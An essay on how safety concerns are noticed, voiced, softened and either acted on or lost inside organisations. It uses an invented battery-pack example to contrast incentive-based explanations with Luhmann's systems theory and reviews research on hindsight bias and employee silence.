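# How safety concerns circulate inside firms, and what firms learn from them

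## A safety concern's path through a firm, and two ways to explain it

A safety concern is a belief, held by someone in or near a firm, that the firm's product or practice may cause serious harm. After many accidents, investigators find that someone held such a belief beforehand and had told a colleague. The British sociologist Barry Turner built a theory of disasters on official inquiries into such accidents. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, describe his central idea as incubation, in which hidden errors and odd events build up inside an organisation long before an accident. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, attributes the delay to people handling information badly. They filter out warning signals or fail to recognise them, nobody acts, and the problems grow. Many of the cases come from aviation, spaceflight, hospitals and oil drilling, and several more came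 in 2026 from the companies that train the most capable AI models.

### From the test bench to the launch meeting

In an invented example, a firm makes battery packs for electric bicycles. Three weeks before the launch of a new model, an engineer named Ines runs a charging test on forty packs and sees one get much hotter than the rest. The batch passes anyway, because the rule for passing is based on the average temperature. Ines can't tell whether the pack has a flaw that could start a fire or whether a sensor slipped. For her observation to do any good, people in the firm have to notice the problem, voice it, pass it upward, bring it up for decision, and remember it.

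She noticed because she looked at the curve for each pack. If the test software had printed only the average, nobody would have seen the hot pack. Turner thought that incubation consisted of such events, which *Barry Turner* quotes him as saying "are discrepant, but are not perceived or are misperceived". Nobody is hiding anything at this point, so encouraging people to speak up would not help.

Voice means raising a problem with someone who could act on it, and silence means knowingly withholding it. A quiet team is not necessarily silent in this sense. *Reading the Wind* points out that people who offer few opinions may have none to withhold. Most researchers use a definition of voice that covers only "informal and discretionary communication", which *Investigating voice in action teams* takes from the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison. A wider definition that includes reports to an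 official hotline works better for studying accidents. Ines could also swap the hot pack for another and rerun the test, which is neither quite voice nor quite silence. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites research by Tucker and Edmondson, who found that front-line staff often solve problems this way, and that the local fix leaves the cause in place and stops the organisation from learning of it.

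Suppose she tells her supervisor, and he writes in his weekly summary "minor thermal variation, within limits". The summary is accurate, but it softens her concern by leaving out the one pack in forty. Organisation theorists call this uncertainty absorption, which means passing on a conclusion without the doubtful evidence behind it. A concern may also fail to get from one unit to another. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) lists, among the common faults behind technological disasters, cases where one unit concludes that a hazardous operation should stop and another never gets the message. It also lists senior managers who lack the technical knowledge to see that a signal could mean catastrophe.

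People soften their own warnings too. In 2017 the crew of Air Canada flight 759 mistook a taxiway where four aircraft stood for the runway and lined up to land on it. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reproduces the radio exchange. The crew mentioned "some lights on the runway" and asked the controller to confirm their clearance. He replied, correctly, that no one else was on the runway, and they carried on. Then a pilot in another aircraft said on the open channel that the plane was on the taxiway, and the controller ordered the crew to abort the landing. The lights belonged to the waiting aircraft, so both messages concerned the same danger, but the controller acted only on the blunt one.

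Uptake is the point at which the firm must decide what to do about a concern. Ines may raise hers at the launch meeting without reaching that point. The product director listens, thanks her, asks the team to keep an eye on things and turns to the packaging without making a decision. Pandolfo and colleagues call this token engagement and class it, along with outright dismissal, as ineffective listening. It seems to be common in medicine. According to *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, inquiries into failures of care have shown that many of the concerns staff voice go unaddressed until disaster is close.

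What happens to a concern depends on its route as well as on who hears it. A formal channel is one the firm has set up for raising concerns, such as a hotline, a named officer or a board committee. Any other route is informal, such as a word in the corridor or a call to a friend in another department. Formal channels differ in what they oblige people to do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-run AI programme, separates mechanisms for reporting from mechanisms for resolution. Reporting makes leaders aware of a dissenting opinion but places little obligation on them to respond. Resolution aims to settle the disputed point, and only resolution guarantees uptake. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, a panel rules on an employee's differing professional opinion, and the employee can appeal.

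Suppose the firm does delay the launch, finds a weak weld and repairs it. Two years later Ines has left, and a different team designing the next pack orders the same weld from the same supplier. The repair did not lead to organisational learning, which is a change in what a firm does that outlasts the people who prompted it, usually because somebody built it into a rule, a test or a design standard. Such learning may correct an error within existing rules and goals (single-loop learning) or change the rules and goals themselves (double-loop learning). However, writing things down can reduce voice. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* discusses photocopier technicians who swapped stories of difficult repairs among themselves. A firm that turns such stories into dated, attributable records can reuse them more easily, but the technicians may become less willing to tell them.

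### Rejected, or never considered

In another version, the launch committee takes up Ines's report, orders a test of two hundred more packs, finds that a sensor had come loose on the hot one, and launches on the planned date. Ines was wrong, and the firm treated her concern properly. From outside, this launch looks just like the one where the director nodded and moved on, because in both cases the files contain a warning and the product ships. The two launches differ in whether anyone with the authority to stop them weighed the evidence and made a decision.

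Pandolfo and colleagues observe that research on speaking up has mostly equated effective listening with agreement, and they object that a speaker may be misguided. If a junior doctor voices a wrong diagnosis, a senior colleague who agrees with it puts the patient at greater risk. A high share of rejected concerns therefore does not prove that a firm fails to listen, and a firm that acted on every concern would be showing poor judgement. A committee can also consider a sound warning and reject it by mistake. Preventing that takes better evidence or better judges. A new hotline would not help, because the warning had already reached the committee.

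### Two accounts of what goes wrong

On the incentives-and-channels account, concerns disappear because people benefit from staying silent or lack a safe, effective way to report. Ines risks being known as a troublemaker, her supervisor risks his bonus if the launch slips, and neither is rewarded for preventing a fire. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes people who keep quiet out of fear from people who keep quiet because they expect no change. Managers can cause both kinds of silence. According to *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention*, the practices that researchers most often blame include dismissive supervision, failure to respond to suggestions, a lack of channels, and treating dissent as disloyalty in promotion decisions. The remedies on this account are to change how people are paid, protect those who report, and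 provide channels for reporting.

The systems-theoretic account comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. As *The Communicative Constitution of the World* (Grothe-Hammer, 2022) explains his theory, an organisation consists of communicated decisions, each of which builds on earlier ones. An earlier decision that frames later ones, such as a rule, goal, reporting line or appointment, is called a decision premise. Ines's private thoughts are not part of the firm, and her remark changes nothing there until a later decision connects to it. The launch checklist has a line for the average temperature but none for the hottest pack, so no decision has to take her remark into account, however brave she is and however well-meaning her director. The remedy is to change the premises so that a report like hers requires a decision.

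Neither school offers a list of forecasts, but their assumptions imply different results when a firm changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| The firm… | Incentives-and-channels account | Systems-theoretic account |
|---|---|---|
| adds a hotline | More people report, above all those with no safe route past their supervisor, and the firm fixes dangers sooner. | More reports arrive, but launches go ahead as before unless a rule obliges someone to decide on each report. |
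| protects reporters | Fear recedes; staff speak earlier and supervisors soften less. | Staff say more, and most of it still has no bearing on the launch criteria. |
| changes who must sign off a launch | Little changes unless the new signatory's pay or career depends less on the launch date. | Much changes: a doubt in the signatory's field now holds up the launch until someone settles it. |
| replaces its managers | Little changes if the successors face the same bonuses and the same penalties for delay. | Something changes, since an appointment is itself a premise, but the effect fades where the old rules and reporting lines remain. |

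The two accounts differ most sharply in the sign-off row. If a firm began requiring a battery-safety engineer's signature, left her pay and protection unchanged, and then found that concerns like Ines's began to reach a decision, that would support Luhmann's account. If reports to a hotline that nobody had to answer started to delay launches, that would support the other account. Real reforms seldom separate the two so clearly. A new signature requirement changes incentives as well as premises, because an engineer who signs the form has more to lose from a fire.

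Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of a review by Morrison, reports that employees with better access to channels such as suggestion boxes used them for helpful ideas but held back what might disturb harmony in the group. This complicates the hotline row because it is evidence against the simple belief that a channel produces candour. A defender of the incentives-and-channels account can fairly answer that suggestion boxes were never a safe place for bad news, but that answer implies that candour depends more on how well employees are protected than on the channel itself.

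Both accounts predict that new managers would help less than the public usually hopes. Neither gives much support to the everyday theory that bad people ignored a warning and better people would have heeded it.

### What an accident hides

Much of the evidence for either account comes from accidents, and anyone who studies an accident already knows how it ended. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, measured how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of how probable it was. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as the real one, whether or not it was. All of them then estimated how probable each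 outcome had been, given the passage.

English-speaking students who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The detail that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses" also seemed highly relevant to students who believed that the British had won, and much less so to those who believed that the British had lost. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

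This is hindsight bias, and it affects how people judge past warnings. Fischhoff was partly inspired by Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls her account of how critics blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been hidden in noise. Ines's hot pack was one of perhaps dozens of oddities in the weeks before the launch, but after a fire it's the only one anybody remembers. An inquiry may even treat the director's nod as a decision to launch despite a warning. Luhmann's theory allows for this because, as Grothe-Hammer notes, members of an organisation can treat even ignoring something as a decision once someone makes an issue of it.

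Researchers disagree about how strong hindsight bias is. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. A register of repeat experiments, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable after the outcome than before it, the reverse of the usual claim. However, their memory of what they had expected did shift towards what happened. The memory result is the troubling one for an inquiry, because a witness who says that he always had doubts about the battery may sincerely misremember. An email from before the launch is better evidence than his testimony.

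Selection is a separate problem that careful reading can't fix, because it determines which warnings are available to read. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, examined cockpit recordings from 172 accidents. Somebody had spoken up about a hazard in all but two of them, according to Psych Safety's *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents*. These figures can't show how often speaking up works, because the set includes only flights that ended in an accident and so leaves out any on which the first officer spoke up and the captain corrected course in time. Recordings of ordinary flights aren't available for comparison. Pandolfo and colleagues explain that cockpit recorders normally overwrite their audio, after 30 minutes in older models and 120 in modern ones, and that investigators recover a recording only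 after an incident. Their own sample of 45 conversations includes near misses, which helps, but leaves out unremarkable flights and flights on which nobody voiced a concern.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a firm receives 200 concerns in a year, and ten of them point to a real danger. Managers act on nine of those ten and on 40 of the 190 false alarms. They set aside the other 151 concerns, of which 150 are false alarms and one is about a danger that later causes a fire. The inquiry correctly finds that managers ignored a warning before the firm's only accident. Readers then picture a firm that ignores warnings, although its managers acted on 90% of the sound ones.

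The 40 false alarms they pursued also took time and money, and no inquiry will ever list them. Firms can err by pursuing too many concerns as well as too few. An issue of Risk&Regulation (2010) on close calls described a tendency to ignore warnings and under-report incidents, but also said that blame encourages frequent but often less meaningful responses. To judge whether a firm listens well, an investigator would need all 200 reports, with the date of each and what managers did about it.

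## Luhmann's account: the firm as a network of decisions

In *Organization and Decision*, Niklas Luhmann (2018) describes organisations as systems that reproduce themselves through decisions. On this view, employees, their worries and the battery packs are outside the firm, and a log of all 200 reports, with what managers did about each, would come close to showing what a firm is. The theory explains how a firm can lose a warning even when nobody who works there is timid, greedy or stupid.

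### Communication as three selections

Most advice on speaking up is based on a model of communication with a sender, a channel and a receiver. In *The Undecidability of Decision*, Åkerstrøm Andersen (2001) traces this model to the communication theorist Claude Shannon and says that many organisation theorists rely on it without having read him. If the model is right, a warning can fail only because the sender was timid, the channel was blocked or the receiver was inattentive.

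Luhmann divided communication into three selections. Information is what someone picks out to convey, utterance is the form they give it, and understanding is how someone else takes it. When Ines, the engineer at the battery firm, finds one pack in forty running hot, she can choose whether to report the temperature or her doubts about the test, and whether to write a memo or joke about it at lunch. But she doesn't control how her supervisor understands her. If he answers "I'll order a new sensor", the firm now has a report of a faulty sensor, whatever she meant. She can object, but her objection is a new message, which he may also misread.

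Understanding in this sense requires only that someone notices that a remark or gesture conveyed something, even if they can't tell what. They don't have to grasp what the speaker had in mind since, as Grothe-Hammer points out, nobody can think inside another person's head. A misunderstanding therefore counts as communication, and it can affect what happens next as much as a correct interpretation would.

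Luhmann's interpreters disagree about messages that nobody answers. Åkerstrøm Andersen holds that communication happens only when someone replies, so an unanswered warning is not a communication. Grothe-Hammer allows for indirect connections. He recalls that reading *All Quiet on the Western Front* changed how he talked when he worked behind a bar, although no observer could have traced his remarks to the novel. His looser version fits safety cases better. A supervisor may read Ines's message, send no answer, and steer the next meeting away from the tests. An investigator who looked only for replies would miss that her message had changed what people in the firm talk about.

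### Thoughts outside the firm, decisions inside it

Luhmann accepted that firms need people, and that communication takes at least two of them. But a thought is a different event from a message, so thirty engineers may each privately distrust the charging test without giving the firm anything to decide. Messages can also change people without persuading them. Grothe-Hammer quotes Luhmann's example of a person who reads that tobacco and butter are bad for one's health. She may not believe it, but from then on she is someone who should know it. Likewise, a supervisor who opens Ines's message becomes someone who should know what it says, even if the supervisor doesn't believe it.

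Friends, families and crowds also communicate, but an organisation differs from them in its reliance on decisions. Luhmann defined a decision as a communication that conveys both a choice and the fact that other choices were available. People who hear "We launch on the fourth" are reminded that the firm could launch later. Luhmann called this a paradox, because the announcement that should settle the matter also shows that it could have gone otherwise. Friends can ignore such an announcement, but Grothe-Hammer explains that ignoring a decision in an organisation creates the need for another, since somebody has to enforce the original, replace it or let the breach pass.

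Luhmann's essay *Die Paradoxie des Entscheidens* ("The Paradox of Deciding") quotes the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's remark that we can decide only questions that are in principle undecidable. All other questions are matters of calculation. If the test data proved that the battery pack was safe, the answer would follow from the data, and the firm would not need to decide whether to launch. It has to decide because some doubt remains. A manager who tells Ines to come back when she has proof is therefore asking her to turn a decision into a calculation, which may be impossible before the launch date.

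### The premises of a decision

No committee can decide everything from scratch, so each decision relies on earlier ones. Luhmann took the term "decision premise" from the economist Herbert Simon and distinguished three kinds. Programmes are rules and goals, such as the battery firm's launch checklist. Communication routes determine who reports to whom and who may give orders. Ines, for example, reports through a supervisor who also answers for the launch date. Personnel decisions determine who holds which post. The firm chose a product director from sales over a candidate from battery chemistry, and that choice affects which questions come up at the launch meeting.

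Some programmes work almost mechanically, so that a given piece of information always leads to the same decision, but most leave room for interpretation. Grothe-Hammer gives the example of a rule that people must clean the shower after every use, which leaves open what counts as clean and what counts as use. A rule against overheating likewise leaves open how hot is too hot, for how long, and where the temperature is measured. People can also suspend a premise by not following it, and they may replace it with a local one. If the test engineers agree among themselves to rerun any test with an odd reading, they have made their own premise, even if head office never learns of it.

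Other premises shape decisions although nobody decided on them. Luhmann called these premises "culture", and they include implicit norms, vague values and collegiality. Even if management requires every employee to raise safety doubts, it can't decide whether colleagues will sigh when someone does. Grothe-Hammer accepts that decisions may influence such habits but argues that they can't directly determine them. If he is right, a programme to "build a safety culture" can change tests, posts and reporting lines, but managers then have to wait to see whether the habits change.

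### How a closed system reacts to the world

Luhmann borrowed the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-production, from the biologist Humberto Maturana. Luhmann argued that an organisation produces its decisions from its own earlier decisions, and that nothing outside can add a decision to the chain. This is called operational closure. The firm is still open to the world. Hyyryläinen (2024), in *Organisaatio Luhmannin autopoieettisen systeemiteorian mukaan tulkittuna*, explains that closure makes this openness possible, because an organisation needs its own codes and decision programmes before anything outside can become information for it.

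A customer might send the battery firm a video of a smoking pack. The complaints desk sorts messages only by whether they deserve a refund, so a clerk would refund the customer within a day and close the case. She would have followed the rules and hidden nothing, but no engineer would see the video. If the complaints form had a third category for heat or smoke that opened an engineering case, the same video would start an investigation. Luhmann called this kind of disturbance to a firm's routine an irritation. The firm's own premises, such as the categories on its form, determine whether it treats the video as grounds for a refund, a technical fault or nothing.

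The clerk's categories also affect what she can notice. According to Åkerstrøm Andersen, anyone who observes uses a distinction and cannot examine that distinction at the same moment. He calls this the blind spot of an observation. Someone else can examine the distinction, which is a reason to have a person outside the complaints desk review how the desk sorts its cases. The reviewer will have a blind spot too, so the review reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

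One remark can also mean several things at once. Grothe-Hammer imagines a film director who says he wants to shoot on a yacht in St Tropez with Taylor Swift. The production manager hears an expense, the photographer hears beautiful pictures and the lawyer hears legal trouble. Similarly, if Ines's report came up at the launch meeting, the finance manager would work out the cost of a delay, and the lawyer would think of a document that a plaintiff might find. Firms usually handle such concerns in separate departments and bring them together in joint meetings. A reporting line that keeps the report of the hot pack inside engineering may preserve its technical meaning, but the people who set the launch date will never have to deal with it.

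Luhmann noticed that technical breakdowns attract attention by themselves. If a charger stops working, somebody complains. The faults that lead to disasters are often vaguer. Nobody can identify their causes in time, and the people who might look into them have other work. A later inquiry makes the problem look precise, but people had to decide how much attention to give it while it was still vague.

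Berrisford (2016) argues in a self-published review, *Luhmann's Autopoietic Social System*, that neither autopoiesis nor operational closure describes organisations well, and that Luhmann gave "autopoiesis" a radically different meaning from Maturana's. He may be right about the biological analogy, but the refund example requires only the more modest claim that a firm's existing categories determine what an outside signal becomes.

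### How doubt disappears between decisions

James March and Herbert Simon introduced the term "uncertainty absorption" in their 1958 book *Organizations* for what Ines's supervisor did when he summarised her hot pack as a "minor thermal variation". The people who receive such a conclusion can hardly check it, so they have to trust the person who drew it. March and Simon saw that this gives influence to the people who summarise, since everyone further along works from their version of the facts.

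Luhmann made the idea more general by arguing that every decision absorbs some uncertainty for later ones. Once the launch committee accepts that the tests are complete, it can discuss the packaging without going back over the tests. Luhmann observes that a decision appears to have reasons behind it, and people can ask about those reasons. The decision gives people who decide later something fixed to work from, though it can't determine what they will do.

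In an invented example, Ines charges forty packs. Thirty-nine reach 41°C and one reaches 68°C. The test report gives only the average, 41.7°C, which is below the limit of 45°C, so the batch passes. The department's status page then shows a green mark for "battery tests", and the slide at the launch meeting reads "Battery: no open issues". Each statement is a fair summary of the one before, but the hot pack disappeared when the report averaged the temperatures. Fear can also make people soften bad news, but this chain would lose the hot pack even if nobody were afraid.

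A firm needs such summaries, because if every manager checked each temperature curve, no one would have time to decide anything. But the firm has to choose which doubts a summary should preserve, since a report that included every odd reading would be too long for anyone to finish. In this case, the report could use one extra line to state the highest reading, 68°C, beside the average, so that the director would see both.

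Luhmann writes that subordinates let their superiors decide and enjoy deciding, although everyone, including the superiors, knows that the people who prepare a decision steer it. An inquiry might blame the product director for approving the launch of an unsafe battery, even though the choice that mattered most may have been made years earlier, when someone decided that the test report should show an average.

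### Risk for some, danger for others

Luhmann contrasted risk with danger, rather than with safety as people usually do, because he thought no decision is safe. If the battery firm delays its launch, for example, it may miss the summer season and lay off staff, and its customers may go on riding an older model with a worse battery. In *Risk*, he treats risk as the possibility that a decision will have unexpected, unlikely and harmful consequences that people can attribute to whoever made the decision. Danger is possible harm that people attribute to something outside themselves, so one observer may see a fire as a risk while another sees the same fire as a danger.

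A battery fire is a risk for the product director, because he decides on the launch and weighs a possible fire against sales. It is a danger for a neighbour who lives above one of the firm's customers and has never owned a bicycle. The customer is somewhere in between, because she chose the bicycle but not the weld inside its battery. Even if all three understand and accept an estimate that one pack in 100,000 will catch fire, the director may call that rate acceptable because he expects to gain from the launch, while the neighbour, who gets nothing in return, may call it outrageous.

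Better measurements or a clearer brochure would not end that quarrel, but not every dispute is like this. If the neighbour believes that one pack in a hundred will burn and the director believes that one in a million will, evidence could bring them much closer together.

The distinction applies inside the firm too. Ines has no say over the launch, so a fire looks to her like harm that other people's decision may cause. The director sees it as one of several things that might go wrong with a decision he has to make either way. Luhmann's distinction suggests that each might take the other's view if they swapped jobs, so their disagreement need not mean that she is anxious or he is reckless.

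Attribution can also change with time. Luhmann pointed out that people may revise their view of a decision once things go wrong, and the decision maker may then complain that he lacked the right information or try to share responsibility. This makes a written warning unwelcome for a reason that has little to do with its content. Without it, the director could describe a fire as bad luck or blame the supplier, but a dated warning in his inbox makes the fire a result of his choice to go ahead. In Luhmann's terms, the warning has turned a danger into a risk for the person who received it. Someone who thinks mainly about incentives would reach a similar conclusion by asking who will get the blame.

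### The same worry in three messages

Changing only the form of Ines's worry in the battery example can also show how much depends on premises. In each version, she suspects that a weak weld made pack 17 overheat, and the launch is three weeks away.

In the first version, she posts in the project's chat channel: "Pack 17 got really hot on charge. Has anyone seen this before?" Two colleagues add a thumbs-up and the conversation moves on. Nobody has broken a rule, because the firm's rules don't require anyone to act on a chat message. The launch is already scheduled and will go ahead unless somebody chooses to stop it. The message may still do some good if a colleague has seen the same thing, or if the director happens to read it and postpones the launch. That depends on who is looking at the channel that afternoon and how much trouble they are willing to take.

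In the second version, the firm adopted a rule a year earlier that no model may ship if any pack in the test batch exceeds 60°C, unless the head of engineering signs a waiver. Ines types 68 into the test system, which records a failure. She does not need to persuade anyone, or even be worried, for the rule to work. The firm now has to find the fault and repeat the test, issue a waiver, or change the rule. The largest difference from the chat message is that doing nothing now stops the launch instead of letting it go ahead.

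However, the rule covers only the problems its writers anticipated. A pack that smelled of solvent but stayed at 40°C would pass. People also have to interpret the rule. Someone may declare a failed test invalid because a sensor was loose, and if the rule does not say who can do that, whether the pack failed may again become a matter of opinion.

In the third version the firm has no temperature rule, but every launch needs the signature of a battery-safety engineer named Tomas. Ines tells him about pack 17. He writes that he will not sign until somebody has cut the pack open and examined the weld. He can refuse without a numerical limit, for example because of a smell. The managers can open the pack, try to convince him with other evidence, replace him or, if the rules allow it, ask a senior manager to overrule him. Somebody has to make each of these decisions and can later be asked to explain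 it. The launch waits in the meantime, as it did after the failed test.

This route fails if Ines doesn't know Tomas or can't reach him in time, or if he gives in to colleagues who want to launch. If he signs forty forms a week, he may also stop reading them, and his signature in the launch file will then no longer show that he has judged the case.

The failed test and the refused signature both lead to uptake, but neither guarantees that the firm will decide well. The head of engineering could sign a waiver in ten minutes because she trusts the average. A stronger rule is also more disruptive when the concern is mistaken. If each of the 200 concerns in the earlier example had been able to stop a launch, the firm would have had to stop for all 190 false alarms. Luhmann's theory helps explain why a concern does or doesn't lead to a decision, but it gives no formula for how many concerns should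 be able to stop a launch.

### Where are the people?

The most common complaint about Luhmann is that he left people out. *Bright, Excellent, Ignored* (Baralou, Wolf and Meissner, 2012) collects several versions of it. The systems theorist John Mingers called Luhmann's view reductive and said it gave too little importance to human activity. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas criticised him for separating social systems, made of communication, from the minds of the people who take part. The complaint matters for the study of accidents because, if a firm consists only of communications, a manager who ignored a warning might seem to have an excuse.

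Defenders reply that the theory separates people from organisations without denying that each affects the other. Baralou and colleagues explain that employees decide whether to join or leave a firm, and accept its rules while they belong to it. They also see an advantage over rival theories, which assume that individuals can change an organisation's structures if they want to. Luhmann thought this might not be possible, so a change of managers may help less than people hope.

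The reply explains what happened, but it does not settle who deserves blame. Someone wrote the test report, someone approved the launch rule, and someone may have known that both were inadequate. Luhmann's theory can help an investigator find those decisions, including ones everybody had forgotten, but the investigator needs a moral or legal standard from outside the theory to say that a person should have decided differently.

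A more serious difficulty is that, according to Åkerstrøm Andersen, a systems theorist should study how organisations observe the world without comparing their observations with the world itself or pointing out their errors. That restriction makes sense for a sociologist who wants to know how a court or a ministry sees things, but it is of little use to someone investigating a fire, who needs to know whether the weld was sound. People may have died because the firm recorded a weak weld as sound. A safety investigator can use Luhmann's theory to trace what happened to Ines's warning, but must go outside it to establish whether she was right.

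### Can managers use it?

Baralou and colleagues report that Luhmann described his theory as labyrinth-like and deliberately kept his prose enigmatic so that readers would not understand it "too quickly". He was also sceptical of control, arguing that the more elaborate a firm's controls become, the more its staff will be drawn to taking shortcuts, relying on informal understandings and limiting what they pass on. A firm that adds a form after every accident may end up knowing less about what its employees do.

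Still, the theory suggests that before adding a hotline, managers could follow one recent concern and see whether any later decision had to refer to it. If none did, the same will probably be true of more reports of that kind. The remedy might be to require an answer, change a test or require a signature, and managers would have to judge which is worth the delay. They would also have to watch how staff use it, because any of the three can become a formality.

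This advice is less distinctive than Luhmann's vocabulary makes it seem, since an experienced safety manager might give it without having read him. The theory adds a reason to look at ordinary rules and reports even when everyone involved seems honest and brave, which is when people are most likely to think the firm has no problem.

### What evidence could count against it

It's hard to say what would prove Luhmann wrong. Baralou and colleagues relate the sociologist David Sciulli's complaint that the theory is so abstract that it is difficult even to criticise. Mayr and Siri (2010), in *Management as a Symbolizing Construction*, note that organisation researchers broadly question the value of "decision" as a theoretical term. Grothe-Hammer discusses one reason, which is that decisions in firms often don't lead to action. He answers on Luhmann's behalf that the failure to act can itself count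 as a decision. But if even coming late to work can count as a decision, no observation could show that an organisation consists of anything other than decisions.

Åkerstrøm Andersen acknowledges a related limitation. He recommends the approach for the questions it raises about how organisations work, but says that whoever adopts it gives up actual explanations. If he is right, the theory can't compete with an account based on incentives, because it isn't meant to explain why warnings fail. Luhmann was more ambitious, at least in places. He argues that people who face a question that only a paradox could answer will replace it with some other distinction that seems plausible to them. He presents this as an empirically testable claim, though it is hard to imagine a test that it would fail.

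The claims about premises are more promising because they concern things a firm can change. If a report is more likely to reach a decision when a rule requires an answer, researchers should be able to observe the difference. But suppose a firm's managers regularly postpone launches because of chat messages that no rule obliges them to read. A follower of Luhmann could say that an unwritten norm of taking chat messages seriously must have been one of the firm's undecided premises. The theory would then fit both a firm that ignores chat messages and one that acts on them. To prevent this, researchers would have to write down a firm's premises, including the unwritten ones, before finding out what happened to its warnings.

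Empirical work of any kind was slow to appear. In 2012 Baralou and colleagues found that Luhmann had made only a small impact on organisation studies compared with the psychologist Karl Weick, who studied sensemaking, or how people interpret confusing events together. They thought journals would be reluctant to publish research based on Luhmann's theory. Ten years later Grothe-Hammer described a dramatic increase in English-language research that draws on the theory. The subjects he lists include organisational membership, the adoption of new technologies, and relations between organisations, families and social movements. These studies suggest that researchers can apply the theory, but their subjects are only distantly related to whether a new signature requirement would have stopped Ines's battery from going on sale.

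A direct test would need a firm's messages from before a series of launches, including launches after which nothing went wrong. One group of researchers could list the rules, reporting lines and habits in force at the time. A second group, without knowing the outcomes, could rate how serious each concern was and how much its sender had to fear. The researchers would then look up which concerns had led to a decision. They could separate the effect of these premises from the effect of fear by comparing chat messages with formal objections that were equally serious and came from people with equally little to fear.

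## Why employees stay silent and managers soften bad news

Ines might never post her message about pack 17. She may fear what would happen to her, or she may expect the message to change nothing. A firm that wants to hear from her needs to know which, because the remedies differ. A promise of protection could help if she is afraid, but not if she believes the launch will go ahead whatever she says. In that case, she would need to see that someone's earlier warning had made a difference.

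### What forty employees kept to themselves

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) draws on interviews with 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and advertising, all part-time MBA students at one university. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell their superiors about an issue they thought important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking to their bosses about problems, and 23% said they were not comfortable at all.

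They most often avoided discussing the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). None of the main categories concerned physical danger, but Ines's report would touch the two most common ones because it implies that somebody designed the charging test badly.

When interviewers asked people why they stayed silent, 30% mentioned a fear of being labelled a troublemaker, a complainer or something similar. Another 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5% feared punishment such as losing a job or a promotion. 20% worried about embarrassing or harming someone else. Most people gave several reasons, so adding up the percentages for the fears would exaggerate how many people were afraid.

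More people worried about what colleagues would think than about formal punishment. One consultant wondered, "will I become an outcast in the family?" Milliken and colleagues suggest that coworkers might trust an employee labeled a troublemaker less and leave her out of conversations. She would then get less help, her work would suffer, and her chances of promotion would fall. This harm is hard to prevent with a rule against retaliation because no manager has to decide to punish her, and an investigator might find only that coworkers didn't invite her to lunch.

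The researchers recruited a small, young sample of volunteers by raffling a restaurant voucher. The interviewers asked about times these employees had stayed silent but didn't count the times they had spoken up. The results show that silence was familiar to these employees, but can't show what share of concerns goes unspoken.

### How a whole firm goes quiet

Of the 34 people who had held something back, 26 said that colleagues knew of the issue and were also uneasy about raising it. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, had already proposed that when employees widely withhold information about potential problems, the causes lie in the organisation rather than in the timidity of particular people. They call this widespread withholding organisational silence.

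*Sounds of Silence* summarises Morrison and Milliken's explanation of why employees stay silent, which begins with top managers. People tend to avoid negative feedback, and managers see it as less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many managers also believe, without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Managers with these beliefs have little reason to ask for criticism or set up ways to receive it. If an engineer objects to a new schedule, they may assume that she dislikes the extra work.

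Employees then share their impressions. Suppose that one of Ines's colleagues criticised an earlier launch and missed a promotion that spring. He may never have been a strong candidate, but his colleagues will say he was passed over for speaking up. Morrison and Milliken expect such stories to exaggerate both the danger and the futility of speaking up, because employees piece them together from second-hand information. Top managers may not notice anything wrong, since they can easily mistake silence for agreement.

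Morrison and Milliken's theory predicts more silence in firms with many levels of hierarchy, centralised decisions, or a top team that has been together for years. Replacing top managers can signal a break with the past, but they expect managers from outside to be more distant from the staff. They built the theory largely from earlier research on feedback and group decisions, so it explains how a firm could become silent but doesn't establish how many firms do.

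*Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010), based on 89 interviews in four units of a large technology firm, found that leaders two to five levels above an employee also affect whether she speaks up. An employee may trust her supervisor completely and still keep quiet because of something the head of engineering once said at a meeting. *Voice in the Void* (Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues, 2024) examines silence from futility as a form of learned helplessness, in which people stop trying after repeated efforts have had no effect. If this is right, a firm that invites concerns and then ignores them may end up hearing fewer than if it had never asked.

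### Rules that nobody states

People sometimes stay silent even when their managers are approachable and nobody has suffered for speaking up. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, attribute some of this silence to taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. They identified these beliefs through interviews at a large corporation, then used a survey to see how generally the beliefs applied. In two further studies, they developed questionnaires for five of the beliefs and found that the answers helped predict silence beyond what other known causes explained.

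Larsen's *In the Presence of Power* gives the number of interviews as 190, while Edmondson, in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, recalls more than 230 at a multinational high-tech company. She and Detert were surprised that employees withheld ideas for improvement as well as bad news. Fear of being blamed for a mistake can hardly explain why employees would keep good ideas from their bosses.

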